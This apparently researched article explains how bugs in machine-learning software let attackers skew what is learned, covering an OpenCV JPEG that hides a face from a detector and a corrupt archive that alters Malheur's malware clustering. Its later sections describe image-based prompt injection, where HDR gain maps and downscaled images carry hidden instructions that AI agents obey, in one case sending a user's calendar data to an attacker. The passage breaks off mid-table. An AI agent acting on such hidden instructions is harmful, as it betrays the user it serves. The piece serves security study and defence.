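# Where bugs in machine learning programs can skew what is learned

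## How a learning program works and where it can go wrong

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. To separate spam from ordinary mail, for example, a programmer gives the program many messages, and the program adjusts a set of numbers, called the model, until they separate the messages well. The code that reads the messages, does the arithmetic and saves the result is ordinary software, and like all software it has bugs. Many bugs cause a crash or an error message, but a bug in a learning program may only shift the numbers, and the program keeps producing answers, some of them wrong. A wrong result with no crash, error or warning is called a silent failure.

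In 2016 researchers at the University of Maryland mapped where such bugs can occur. Octavian Suciu (2016) presented the work, *Summoning Demons*, at a workshop on reliable machine learning, and Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) gave a full account in a paper of the same name. The researchers started from a diagram of the stages that many learning algorithms share and considered what a bug at each stage could do. This gave them an attack surface, which is the set of all places where an adversary can influence what the program does.

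The diagram covers two kinds of algorithm. In supervised learning, the examples come with correct answers, or labels, and the program learns to predict the label of a new sample. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels, and the program groups similar samples.

### One small classifier, stage by stage

*Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains supervised learning with a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The sample review calls a film hokey and second-rate but is favourable overall. The program uses six features and gives the review a 0.70 probability of being positive. A version with two of those features and made-up weights can be worked through by hand.

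The first step is feature extraction, in which the program counts how many words in the text are on a list of positive words and how many are on a list of negative words. The sample review has three positive words and two negative, so it becomes the row (3, 2). The rows from many reviews form the feature matrix, the table of numbers that the learning algorithm receives.

Normalisation then puts the features on comparable ranges. One common formula subtracts a feature's smallest value and divides by the difference between its largest and smallest values. If counts of positive words in the training reviews range from 0 to 6 and counts of negative words from 0 to 8, then (3, 2) becomes (0.5, 0.25). Some programs skip this step.

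To make a prediction, the program multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the results, and adds a number called the bias. Suppose the weights are 1 and −4 and the bias is 0. The score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−4) + 0 = −0.5. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into the probability that the review is positive, here 0.378. Since this is below 0.5, the program wrongly labels the review negative.

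The cost function measures how wrong a prediction is. For a review whose correct label is positive, the usual cost is minus the natural logarithm of the predicted probability that the review is positive. A predicted probability of 0.378 gives a cost of −ln 0.378, or about 0.97. A perfect prediction would have a cost of 0.

The minimisation step changes the model to reduce that cost. In this kind of classifier, each weight changes by the error (1 − 0.378 = 0.622) times the feature's value times a step size, set to 1 here for simplicity. The weights become 1.311 and −3.844, and the bias becomes 0.622. The same review now gets a probability of 0.579 and a cost of 0.55, so the model classifies it as positive. Real training repeats this over many reviews until the cost stops falling.

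Only a model of three numbers remains. Training and use normally happen at different times, so the program has to store the model and load it later. The form in which it holds the numbers is the model representation. If the saving code dropped everything after the decimal point, the file would hold 1, −3 and 0, and the sample review would again be classified as negative, with a score of 0.44.

Once trained, the program puts a new review through the same extraction and normalisation, then applies the prediction formula. It doesn't compute a cost or update its parameters. A review with one positive word and four negative ones gets a 0.25 probability of being positive, so the program labels it negative.

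Clustering starts with the same feature matrix but uses a distance measure instead of labels. If three normalised reviews are at (0.5, 0.25), (0.4, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.9), the straight-line distance is 0.11 from the first to the second and 0.76 from the first to the third, so a clustering program would put the first two together.

This small example has features in common with larger learning programs. Jurafsky and Martin give every supervised classifier the same four components: a representation of the input, a function that classifies, an objective to optimise and an algorithm that optimises it. They describe a neural network as essentially a stack of classifiers like this one. Stevens and colleagues concede that no single diagram may fit every algorithm. They chose repeated minimisation and clustering because both are so common.

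### What a bug at each stage can do

Several steps in the example are decision points, meaning their results shape what the program learns or outputs. An adversary who corrupts one may achieve any of several outcomes.

Poisoning corrupts training so that the learned model is wrong. Evasion causes a wrong output for a chosen input without changing the model. Misclustering puts samples in the wrong groups. It is selective if it moves one particular sample and complete if the clusters as a whole no longer reflect the data. Suppressed output means the program fails to produce a result it should have given. Denial of service means the program crashes, hangs or stops reading its data, which makes it temporarily unusable. Stevens and colleagues treat suppressed output and denial of service together. Code execution lets the adversary run their own instructions on the machine and then dictate any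 output.

Stevens and colleagues matched these outcomes to the stages as follows. The number faults in the middle column get their explanation further on.

| Stage | What goes wrong | What an adversary can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Feature extraction | The code checks its input too little | Poisoning, evasion or misclustering; denial of service; code execution |
| Prediction | Overflow, underflow, NaN or lost precision | Poisoning or evasion |
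| Cost function | Overflow, underflow, NaN or lost precision | Poisoning; denial of service |
| Minimisation step | Overflow, underflow, NaN or lost precision | Poisoning; denial of service |
| Model representation | Lost precision | Poisoning or evasion |
| Clustering | Overflow, underflow, NaN or lost precision | Misclustering |

Most of this table is inferred from the diagram rather than from recorded bugs. Stevens, Suciu and colleagues found seven bugs in real software. In their paper, they place six in feature extraction and one in model representation, but in their slides they move one of the six to clustering. They argued that bugs in prediction, the cost function and the minimisation step could also skew what is learned, but they had no examples.

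Feature extraction has the longest list of outcomes because it sits between the rest of the program and the outside. Stevens and colleagues call it the "sole communication port" between the two and conclude that every external attack must go through it. Someone who writes a film review, for example, cannot touch the weights or the cost. He can only supply text, which the extraction code turns into numbers before the later stages use it. He can therefore exploit a prediction formula that fails on huge numbers only if the extraction code lets a huge number through. It is not always clear what that code should reject. Most of the images that crashed OpenCV, a widely used computer vision library, were valid in the sense that a viewer could display them.

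The rule does not hold for training labels, which also come from outside but go to the cost function without passing through the word counter. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, accordingly treats control over labels separately from control over samples in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The rule also does not hold for someone who supplies part of the program itself.

Corruption can spread through a program in two ways. It can pass directly from one stage to the next, because each stage's output is the next one's input. If the counter outputs 3,000 positive words instead of 3, every later stage will calculate correctly but with a false number. Corruption can also spread through the computer's memory, where a program keeps its data side by side. Extraction code that writes past the end of its own area overwrites whatever lies next to it, which may be the rows of other people's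 samples. Stevens and colleagues rest much of their case on this possibility, which they demonstrated with Malheur, a program that groups malware. An adversary who only chooses his inputs cleverly controls his own rows of the feature matrix, while one who exploits a memory bug may be able to change every row. For this reason, they describe attacks through bugs as "strictly more powerful". The description fits memory bugs well, but a small rounding fault would not let an adversary change other people's rows.

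### How numbers fail inside a computer

Most of the table's middle column concerns floating-point numbers, the usual way in which computers approximate real numbers. A floating-point number consists of a limited number of digits and an exponent that says where the point goes, much like 6.02 × 10²³. Both parts have a fixed size, so there is a largest number, a smallest positive number and a limit on precision. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, give these limits for the common formats:

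| Format | Binary digits of precision | Largest number | Smallest positive number |
|---|---|---|---|
| binary16 | 11 | about 65,500 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| binary32 | 24 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| binary64 | 53 | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 4.9 × 10⁻³²⁴ |

Rounding is the mildest fault. When a result needs more digits than the format has, the computer returns a nearby number that fits. In binary16, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048, because 2,049 needs twelve binary digits and the format holds only eleven. Converting a number to a smaller format loses precision in the same way.

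Overflow occurs when a result is too large for the format, and the computer normally returns infinity. It can happen in the middle of a calculation even when the final answer would fit. Suppose a clustering program compares two samples whose features differ by 300 and by 400. The distance between them is the square root of 300² + 400², which is 500. But 300² is already too large for binary16, so the program computes the distance as infinite. It does the same for any other sample that far away, so it cannot determine which is nearer.

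Underflow is the opposite case, in which a result is too close to zero for the format to hold accurately. In binary16, 0.0001 × 0.0001 gives 0. If the program then divides by that result or takes its logarithm, it gets an infinity.

Some operations have no meaningful answer, such as 0/0, infinity divided by infinity, infinity minus infinity, zero times infinity and the square root of a negative number. The floating-point standard, which dates from 1985, represents their results with a special value called NaN, short for "not a number". Some earlier computers halted at such an operation. Boldo and colleagues think that was generally a poor decision, since one undefined and perhaps unimportant value could stop a long calculation with thousands of useful results.

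NaN spreads through a calculation because an arithmetic operation with a NaN among its inputs returns NaN. Checking whether a NaN is less than, greater than or equal to a number always returns "false" (Goldberg, 1991).

The film-review program can show how these faults combine. Suppose that it works in binary16, that a bug makes it skip normalisation, and that the review with one positive word and four negative ones is now in the training data, correctly labelled negative. The raw counts give a score of about −13.4. Computing the sigmoid requires e^13.4, which is over 600,000 and overflows to infinity, so the predicted probability is 1/(1 + infinity), or 0. This does little harm by itself, since the correct probability is almost 0. But the full cost formula covers both labels: −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a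 negative one. With y = 0 and p = 0, the first term is zero times minus infinity, which makes the cost NaN, even though the prediction was right and the cost should have been close to 0.

If the minimisation step computes its update from that cost, every weight becomes NaN, and so does every later prediction. The program labels a review positive if the probability is above 0.5 and negative otherwise. Since NaN > 0.5 is false, it now labels every review negative and reports no error. Whether training stops depends on how the programmer wrote the stopping test. A loop that runs until the cost falls below 0.01 will never end, but one that runs while the cost is above 0.01 will stop at once, as if training had succeeded.

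Checking the final output for NaN does not catch every case, because a function may ignore a NaN input when its other inputs already determine the result. The standard suggests, for instance, that the distance formula should return infinity if one input is infinite, even if the other is NaN.

When a floating-point exception such as overflow occurs, the computer by default delivers a result, sets a status flag and carries on, as Goldberg describes. The user gets no warning unless the program checks the flag. According to Boldo and colleagues, the design of modern processors makes it almost hopeless to check the flags without losing much speed. They add that overflow, underflow and total loss of accuracy are fairly rare in binary64 but can occur very quickly in small formats, and that neural network training uses formats of 16 bits, 8 bits or even fewer for speed. Some of the damage is noticeable,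 though, and *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions* (Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues, 2025) lists crashes and wasted computing resources alongside incorrect output among the effects of numerical bugs.

### Bugs, weak algorithms and malicious code

A wrong label does not prove that there is a bug. The film-review program could mislabel a hostile review for three quite different reasons.

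A learning program may have an implementation bug, a fault that makes the code compute something other than the intended algorithm. For example, it may skip normalisation. In their slides, Stevens and colleagues describe such code as diverging from the algorithm's specification by stopping early, taking an unintended branch or changing the contents of memory.

The algorithm itself may be weak even if the code is correct. The review with one positive word and four negative ones got a probability of 0.25. If its writer adds five more pleasant words, the probability rises to 0.503 and the label changes to positive. The program calculates this correctly, but counting words is a poor guide to opinion, and a reviewer who knows this can exploit it. Most research on attacks against machine learning concerns such weaknesses, often involving changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice.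 NIST defines the field as the study of attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of these systems, and leaves design and implementation flaws out of its taxonomy. A programmer can usually fix a bug once it is found, but the known defences against manipulated inputs have drawbacks, and NIST describes an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

The third possibility is malicious code, such as a line somebody added to label every review of a certain studio's films positive. This is not a bug in the ordinary sense, because the line does what its author intended, even though the program's owner never wanted it. NIST lists "source code control" among the capabilities an attacker may have, and gives as examples changes to the random number generator or to third-party libraries, which are often open source. A reader of the code may find it hard to tell whether a faulty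 line is malicious or a mistake.

Poisoning and evasion can follow from any of the three causes. Both terms describe what happened to the model or its output, so identifying the cause requires separate evidence.

In 2016, Stevens and colleagues considered an adversary who can read the program's source code and control some of its inputs, but cannot prevent benign users from providing theirs. They considered this realistic because much machine learning software is open source and programs such as malware classifiers take in files from many senders, some of them hostile. The adversary wants wrong outputs that nobody notices, rather than the usual goals of computer intrusion, such as control of a remote machine. Code execution would give him the most power, but a weaker attack may suit him better because it is easier to hide. An earlier version of the paper, by Stevens, Suciu and colleagues,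 ranked denial of service as the weakest form of control. The 2017 version omits that ranking and says only that such attacks could also benefit the attacker.

An input adversary controls only some of the data that the program reads. He may know the code in every detail but cannot change it, so he depends on a bug or a weakness of the algorithm that is already there. A supplier adversary provides code, a library or a model file that the program uses. He does not have to get past feature extraction, because a library can act at whichever stage calls it and a model file arrives after training. He can also write the fault himself and make it look like an accident. Some faults do damage without either kind of adversary, such as a mistake by the program's developers that no outside input can trigger.

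## An image bug that hides a face from a detector

If the code that opens an image file has a bug, an adversary can control what a face detector receives by supplying only a file. Stevens and colleagues found such a bug in OpenCV and produced a JPEG file that Google Photos displays as an ordinary portrait. OpenCV renders only part of the picture, and its detector finds no face. The failure is silent because the program runs to the end as if nobody were in the picture.

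A JPEG file holds compressed data and a header with details such as the picture's width and height. Code called a decoder turns these into a grid of pixels, the coloured dots that make up a picture. Decoding is part of feature extraction, and the detector works only on the resulting grid. If the decoder leaves out half of a face, the detector cannot recover the missing half, however well it was trained.

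### Turning wrong answers into crashes

Fuzzing tests software by running it on huge numbers of random or damaged inputs and recording which ones make it fail. The Maryland researchers used a fuzzer called American Fuzzy Lop. It starts from a sample file, the seed, and makes altered copies, for example by flipping single bits. It tracks which branches of the code each copy triggers. When a copy triggers a new branch, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further, so over many rounds it reaches code that purely random files would hardly ever reach. It saves the files that crash the program and tries to discard those that repeat a crash it already has.

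This method suits memory errors, which often end in a crash. It does not work for a missed face, because the program exits normally whether or not it finds the face. Stevens and colleagues worked around this with what they call steered fuzzing, in which the tester modifies the program under test and leaves the fuzzer unchanged.

The tester starts with an image whose correct outcome is known, such as a portrait in which OpenCV finds a face. An altered copy can make the program crash, find a face or find no face. The tester wants only the copies in which the program finds no face.

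OpenCV crashed on what the researchers call a "disturbingly large number" of altered files, and these real crashes would overwhelm the search. The tester therefore adds a handler around the code that parses the image. When that code tries to use memory it isn't allowed to access, the operating system sends the program a signal, and the handler ends the program quietly, so the fuzzer records a normal exit and goes on to the next file.

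The last change adds a line just after the decision point, which here is the step that returns the list of faces. If the list is empty, the line crashes the program by writing to an invalid address. The fuzzer, which still looks only for crashes, therefore saves the files in which the detector has missed the face.

A tester can put the same kind of check after other decision points, for example to crash the program when the loss becomes NaN. The check doesn't show why the answer changed, though. If the fuzzer damages the portrait so badly that no face is left, the list of faces is also empty, and the detector is right. Someone has to open the saved files in other software to see whether a face is still there, which is one reason the method is only semi-automatic.

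Coverage tracking also helps less once the image has reached the model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) tested a classifier of handwritten digits in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* and found that almost all images take the same path through the code, because every image passes through the same layers of calculation. A fuzzer that looks for new branches gets little guidance there and could easily miss a simple division by zero. A decoder has many branches for different headers, colour formats and kinds of damage, which probably explains why a search aimed at the detector's output found a fault in the decoder.

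### A portrait without a face

The seed for the OpenCV search was a head-and-shoulders picture of a person, and the program being fuzzed was the face-detection sample in OpenCV's source code. After 10.1 million mutations, the fuzzer produced the portrait that OpenCV only partly renders. In all five trials, the method produced images that trigger the rendering bug. This shows that the search is repeatable, but not how many photographs or detectors an attacker could use it on.

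The usual way to fool an image classifier is to change the image's pixels slightly, without interfering with the decoder. The attacker works out how each pixel affects the model's error and shifts it in the direction that increases the error. The result, called an adversarial example, looks unchanged to a person but gets a wrong label. To make one, the attacker typically needs the model itself, a substitute that behaves like it, or the chance to query it many times.

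The OpenCV attack needs none of these, because it does not depend on what the model has learned. Stevens and colleagues emphasise that it requires no queries to the model, and the finished image works at the first attempt. The attacker does the millions of trial runs beforehand, on their own copy of the software. A retrained or more accurate detector would still miss the face as long as it got its pixels from the same decoder.

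However, the attack depends entirely on one fault in the decoder, so correcting that fault stops it, while adversarial examples have no comparable fix. Once the decoder renders the file properly, the detector receives the whole portrait and is as likely to find the face as it was with the seed.

The attacker also has to get a file to the decoder. Stevens and colleagues suggest physical security systems as a target, but there the surveillance camera supplies the JPEG, not the person walking past it. Xiao and colleagues consider malformed input less of a risk when a program reads directly from a built-in sensor, although they point out that an attacker might compromise the sensor or imitate it in messages to a server. The hidden portrait is a more natural threat to a service that accepts uploaded pictures, where the user would be an input adversary.

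### Two memory bugs and a filter

The researchers found two more bugs in how OpenCV handles images. Both corrupt memory and are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. CVE-2016-1516 is a double free, which means that the program releases the same block of memory twice. This can damage the records of which memory is in use, and an attacker may be able to use this damage to take control of the program. With CVE-2016-1517, a file with corrupt sections can crash the program.

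It is less clear how much an attacker could do with the double free. Stevens and colleagues list it as exploited and give its impact as arbitrary code execution, but in the text they support this by pointing to similar bugs in other image software that gave attackers control of a machine. Linux distributors also rate the bug differently. Red Hat's *CVE-2016-1516* (2016) describes a possible application crash and scores it 3.3 out of 10, while Ubuntu's *CVE-2016-1516* (2017) includes possible code execution and scores it 8.8. All of them accept that the bug can cause a crash.

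As a possible defence, Stevens and colleagues proposed checking each image with a second library before OpenCV opens it. Their filter loads the file completely with the Python Imaging Library and rejects it if that raises an error. They tried the filter on 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, and 7 got through. The paper reports this as a false negative rate of 0.0022%, but 7 divided by 3,197 is 0.0022, or about 0.22%, which is still low. The photo site Flickr's image-processing system let through 6.

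These figures seem to conflict with the paper's remark that most of the crashing images could be displayed. Ordinary viewers might be more tolerant, displaying whatever they can decode from a damaged file that a stricter library would reject. But Flickr's system is also built to display pictures, and it rejected nearly all of them. Stevens and colleagues do not explain the difference.

More seriously, the filter passes the portraits that hide a face, because they are correctly formatted JPEG files and load without an error. Checking only whether another program can open a file will prevent many crashes, but it cannot detect that OpenCV will produce a different picture from the same data.

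### Overwriting the answer in memory

Xiao and colleagues, from the security company Qihoo 360 and two American universities, looked for bugs in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three popular frameworks for building neural networks. A framework supplies ready-made parts, so a developer can design a model without writing the code for reading files or multiplying matrices. It also depends on libraries written by other people, and Caffe alone used 137 of them, including OpenCV. The team listed 15 bugs with CVE numbers, 11 of them in OpenCV.

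Most of the 15 bugs crash a program, hang it or exhaust its memory. Xiao and colleagues also describe two ways memory corruption could produce a wrong label. An attacker could overwrite the classification result in memory, or could redirect the program so that it skips parts of the model or runs them in the wrong order. In both cases the model's weights stay unchanged, and the picture might too.

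Their example of overwriting comes from OpenCV's decoder for bitmaps, a simple image format. Some bitmaps store their rows from bottom to top, so the decoder starts writing at the last row, whose position it calculates from the image's height and the length of a row. OpenCV did not check the dimensions first, so a malformed file could push that position outside the memory set aside for the picture. The decoder would then write pixel values over whatever was there. The published patch requires the width and height to be positive and below fixed limits, and limits the total number of pixels.

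Xiao and colleagues say only that this bug "can potentially overwrite classification results", and they report no experiment in which it did. GitLab's *CVE-2017-12601* (2021) describes an overflow in the same decoding function, and Xiao and colleagues list the threat from that overflow as a crash. An attacker who wanted a particular wrong label would need the faulty write to be able to reach the result in memory, and would need to know where the result was. A careless attempt would more likely crash the program.

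The team did demonstrate the more drastic outcome, using a crafted image to take remote control of the machine that ran a sample classifier from Caffe. The attack used another bug in the bitmap code. The file specified how many colours its palette contained, and OpenCV copied that many entries into a fixed-size space without checking that they would fit. Control of the machine would also let an attacker evade detection, though it would leave more traces than hiding a face from the detector.

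NVD's *CVE-2018-7712*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, lists the new size check as a denial-of-service bug because an oversized image makes it fail. According to a note in the entry disputing this, the check raises an ordinary exception, an error that the calling program can catch. A program that does not catch it will stop with an error before the decoder writes anything out of bounds.

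### Whether the developers confirmed the bugs

The two teams give different accounts of the earlier OpenCV bugs. Stevens and colleagues write that by 27 January 2016 the OpenCV maintainers had acknowledged three vulnerabilities and would address them in future releases. Xiao and colleagues, citing the public OpenCV bug report they consulted on 3 September 2017, write that the Maryland team had not found or released any vulnerability that OpenCV's developers confirmed.

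The CVE numbers do not show which of them is right. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2016-1516* (2017), the CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that handles vulnerability reports, reserved the number on 7 January 2016 and published the entry in April 2017. Because an outside body assigned the number, it does not prove that OpenCV's developers had reproduced the bug.

In a message to the Linux distribution Debian, *Bug#872043*, Bonaccorso (2017) wrote on 13 August 2017 that the reporters were not helping OpenCV's developers identify the issues and had not replied to several requests. He added that he could not really test which versions had the fault. Most plausibly, the developers accepted the report in early 2016 but never got enough detail to find the bugs. If so, both teams are right, because one means that the developers received the report and the other that they verified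 it.

Later advisories list the bugs as fixed. GCVE's *GHSA-CVHW-2593-5J2Q* (2021) gives OpenCV 3.3.1 as the version that fixed the double free, and Vulners' *GHSA-FFFJ-9QWG-QMH5* gives the same version for the crash from corrupt sections. Both refer to the same code change, pull request 9376, as does Vulners' *GHSA-6V6P-P97V-G2P7*, which covers one of the bugs that Xiao and colleagues found. The advisories do not explain why they share this change. The teams may have found some of the same faults in different ways, or a general safeguard such as the size limit may have blocked several kinds of malformed file at once.

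The rendering bug has no CVE number, so none of these advisories covers it. Even for the bugs they do cover, a patch stops the attack only on machines that install it. Debian's *CVE-2016-1516* shows that the older Debian release stretch got the fix in a security update announced in October 2021, more than four years after Bonaccorso's message.

### Damaged files that decoders read differently

The underlying problem can occur without a memory error. When an image file is damaged, a decoder can reject it, fill in the missing part or return whatever it has. Decoders differ in which of these they do, and so may two functions in the same library. In *imdecode, imread mismatch*, OpenCV user jpmccaffery (2015) describes cutting JPEG files off about halfway and opening them with two functions. The one that reads from disk filled the missing area with a flat value, while the one that reads from memory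 returned an empty image for the same bytes.

A report on GitHub describes a larger gap between decoders. The small library stb_image returned a 720 by 1,480 pixel picture from a file that libjpeg-turbo rejected because it lacked the marker that comes before the compressed picture data. Some other software detects damage but doesn't report it to the program that requested the picture. Qt, a toolkit for building applications, can print a warning about corrupt JPEG data, but according to a bug report, the program has no way to retrieve that warning. A learning program built on such a decoder would receive the damaged picture as if it were sound.

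This kind of mismatch can also affect training. Xiao and colleagues observed that the frameworks and ordinary desktop viewers parse some images differently, and warned that an attacker could use this to poison a training set. The person in charge of the data would open a suspicious picture, see nothing wrong and approve it, while the framework trained on a different image.

### Valid files with two appearances

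People and programs can also get different pictures from a valid file. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) give the clearest parallel to the hidden face in *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*. They used high dynamic range (HDR), a feature of newer photographs that allows brighter highlights and more detail in shadows. An HDR photo can contain an ordinary picture and a gain map, which specifies how much a suitable screen should brighten or darken each pixel. Older software ignores the gain map and shows the ordinary picture.

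The two versions normally show the same scene, but the arithmetic doesn't require this. Apart from small corrections, the viewer multiplies each pixel's brightness by 2 to the power of its gain, so a gain of 1 doubles the brightness and a gain of −2 cuts it to a quarter. With a separate gain for each colour of each pixel, the map can turn one picture into an entirely different one. Shen and colleagues built files in which automated systems read a harmless picture while people with HDR screens see a different one.

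They tested the files on six commercial moderation services and nine models that interpret images, using 100 sexual images that all six services flagged when sent directly. No service or model detected anything in the disguised versions. Like the OpenCV portrait, the attack requires no queries to the model, and a better model would not help, because the harmful picture never reaches it.

Shen and colleagues also gave disguised images to five AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as sending email. In 120 cases per agent, the user saw a picture with the correct details, while the agent read a version with altered ones, such as a different recipient. The agents followed the altered version in 95% to 100% of cases. In a second test, the agents had to choose images suitable for a general audience. Four published the harmful images at least 98% of the time. The fifth, DeepSeek Harness,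 did so in only 32% of cases, because it repeatedly rechecked the images and inspected the data stored with them. This took an average of 7.8 minutes per task, compared with about one minute for the others.

The attack fails if a website removes the gain map or the viewer's screen does not support HDR. Shen and colleagues expect both obstacles to become less common as more phones, browsers and social networks adopt the format. They also cite earlier work that found the same kind of mismatch in other files. Two programs can extract different contents from one ZIP archive, and the text that software extracts from a PDF can differ from what appears on screen.

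### Pictures that change when they shrink

Many systems shrink large images before passing them to a model, which gives an attacker another way to make the two views differ. The simplest method of shrinking an image to a quarter of its width and height keeps one pixel in every sixteen. An attacker who alters only those pixels changes about 6% of the original but controls the entire smaller image. Other methods blend neighbouring pixels but give some much more weight than others, so an attacker can focus on those.

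Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how the security company used this against several products built on Google's Gemini models. In one demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking image to Gemini's command-line tool. The reduced version contained written instructions, which the model followed by sending the user's calendar data to an attacker's address. The user saw no preview of the reduced image, and the calendar connection was set to let the model act without asking for approval. Trail of Bits first had to identify how each product shrank images, because libraries such as OpenCV and Pillow implement the same method differently.

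Success rates vary widely with the set-up. *Chameleon* (2025) reports that a program that adapts its hidden instructions to the target succeeded in 84.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1% for fixed attacks. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested text that becomes readable only when an image shrinks drastically, and reports an average success rate of 58.75% against four commercial models. The rate fell to 17.68% when the reduced image still measured 128 by 128 pixels, and to 5.60% at 336 by 336. Web-browsing agents noticed the hidden instructions more often than with ordinary images but acted on them in only about 4% of cases. The danger is therefore greatest in systems that shrink images severely and let a model act unsupervised.

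Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) proved in *Certified Interface Aliases* that some of this confusion is impossible for any model to correct. Suppose that a program shrinks a picture by averaging neighbouring pixels in pairs. Pixels with values 100 and 100 become 100, and so do pixels with values 60 and 140. The originals look different, but the model receives identical numbers. Cakiroglu and colleagues applied this idea to the exact whole-number arithmetic of real image software, looking for pairs of pictures that become identical but have opposite correct answers to the same question. They could construct such pairs for 17 of the 20 configurations they examined. For the other three, they proved that their method could not produce a pair, for instance because the necessary change would exceed the range of pixel values.

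None of these recent attacks needs an implementation bug. The resizing code works as its designers intended, and a program that ignores a gain map follows the format correctly. The mismatch that hid the face in OpenCV persists in new forms, and a patch to one decoder will not remove it. Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads, or at least to show users the exact image that the model receives, rather than look for the safest shrinking method. It also recommends that software ask for confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

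Shen and colleagues tried automatically comparing the two versions of a picture in an HDR file. Their test looks for differences in structure and colour that a change of brightness cannot explain. Checking each version for harmful content is not enough, because two harmless pictures can show different email addresses. The test caught all 600 disguised images and wrongly flagged one of 134 genuine camera photos. When they altered text to try to defeat the test, 1 attempt in 100 succeeded.

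A similar comparison between two decoders might have exposed the OpenCV portrait, which looked plainly different in Google Photos. The comparison would have to allow for the small differences that normally arise between decoders, and the second decoder could have memory bugs too.

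## A corrupt archive that changes how malware is clustered

The hidden portrait changed only a detector's output for the attacker's own picture. With Malheur, a program that groups malware, Stevens and colleagues used one crafted file to change other people's samples.

### How Malheur groups malware

Malware writers disguise the same program as many different files, but the disguised copies behave in much the same way when they run. *Automatic Analysis of Malware Behavior using Machine Learning* (Rieck, Trinius and colleagues, 2011) describes how Malheur uses this similarity. An analyst first runs each file in a sandbox, a closed environment that records the program's requests to the operating system, such as a request to move a file, and lists them in order in a report.

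Malheur turns each report into a row of the feature matrix. Each column stands for a short sequence of requests, and the row has a 1 if the report contains that sequence and a 0 if it doesn't. If the sequences are two requests long, a program that opens, writes, opens and writes has the sequences open–write and write–open. One that opens once and writes twice has open–write and write–write.

Long reports contain more sequences than short ones, so Malheur makes them comparable by dividing each row by its vector length (the square root of the sum of its squared values). The rows for these two programs both have length √2, and after the division the straight-line distance between them is 1. Reports with identical sequences are at distance 0, and reports with no sequence in common are at distance √2, or about 1.41.

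Clustering starts with every report in its own group. The program repeatedly merges the two closest groups until the closest two are farther apart than a set threshold. Malheur measures the distance between two groups as the distance between their two most distant members, a rule called complete linkage. To save time, it clusters only a few typical reports, called prototypes, and then puts every other report in the group of its nearest prototype. On 3,133 reports from 24 known malware families, the method scored 0.95, where 1 means it recovered the families perfectly.

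Malheur compares each new batch of reports with the groups it has already found and filters out known malware, so that analysts can concentrate on what is new. A malware author could therefore benefit from a wrong grouping, because a new program placed in an old group may get no attention. Malheur also keeps its groups from one batch to the next, so a wrong group can cause more errors in later batches.

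### From an archive to other people's samples

Malheur can read reports from compressed archives, which it opens with the libarchive library. Stevens and colleagues found a flaw, CVE-2016-1541, in this library. They describe it as a fault in handling .tar.gz archives, but NVD's *CVE-2016-1541 Detail* places it in the code that reads ZIP files.

The developers' own explanation, *Fix CVE-2016-1541 (buffer overflow zip_read_mac_metadata)*, also concerns ZIP files. A ZIP archive records a compressed and an uncompressed size for each item. When libarchive read certain Apple metadata, it used the uncompressed size to reserve memory and the compressed size to limit how much it copied. Both sizes come from the archive, so an attacker can choose them. If the uncompressed size is given as 100 bytes and the compressed size as 5,000, libarchive can write up to 4,900 bytes past the end of the reserved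 memory.

An attacker could use this flaw to run code on the machine. CERT Coordination Center's *libarchive contains a heap-based buffer overflow due to improper input validation* (2016) says the attacker must first persuade a user to unzip the file. That is less of an obstacle when a program such as Malheur opens archives as part of its normal work. The flaw is better documented than the OpenCV bugs. Cisco's security researchers also tested it, and Talos' *Libarchive zip zip_read_mac_metadata Code Execution Vulnerability* (2016) scores it 7.8 out of 10.

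The second bug is in Malheur itself. While building the feature matrix, Malheur wrote to a list at a position that depended on the file it was reading, without checking that the position was inside the list. A corrupt archive could therefore make it write outside the list and overwrite other data in the program's memory. Stevens and colleagues searched for such archives with steered fuzzing, the method that had produced the hidden portrait. This time they made Malheur crash whenever it was about to overwrite stored feature values, so the fuzzer saved the archives that could do this.

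The paper says that, with enough time, the fuzzer can produce files that increasingly skew the clustering of harmless samples. It does not report how many samples changed groups in the tests.

The demonstration also ran with address space layout randomisation switched off. This protection places a program's data at different addresses each time it runs, so an attacker cannot predict where the feature values will be. With it on, the attacker would need a second bug that reveals the addresses. Success also varied between operating systems and types of processor, and the paper gives no rates. The write can therefore reach other samples' values under favourable conditions, but it is unknown how often it would do so on an ordinary installation.

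The attacker must also get the crafted archive into Malheur. Submitting malware to the sandbox is not enough, because the sandbox writes the report and the analyst's own software would normally pack it into an archive. Malheur's user would have to accept packed reports from outside, for example from a shared collection.

Malheur's maintainer added the missing check on 6 March 2016, and libarchive released its own fix in version 3.2.0 on 1 May. With both fixes, the software rejects the corrupt archives.

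### One wrong value among four samples

A small example shows how overwriting one value can change the groups. Suppose four samples have a single feature each, with values 1.0, 1.2, 5.0 and 5.1, and a program merges groups by complete linkage while they are less than 2.5 apart. It finds two groups, one with 1.0 and 1.2 and the other with 5.0 and 5.1. An attacker then overwrites the second sample's value. The table gives the resulting groups with and without min–max scaling, which maps the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1. The threshold is 0.6 with scaling and 2.5 without.

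| Second sample | Groups without scaling | Groups with min–max scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (correct) | {1.0, 1.2}, {5.0, 5.1} | {1.0, 1.2}, {5.0, 5.1} |
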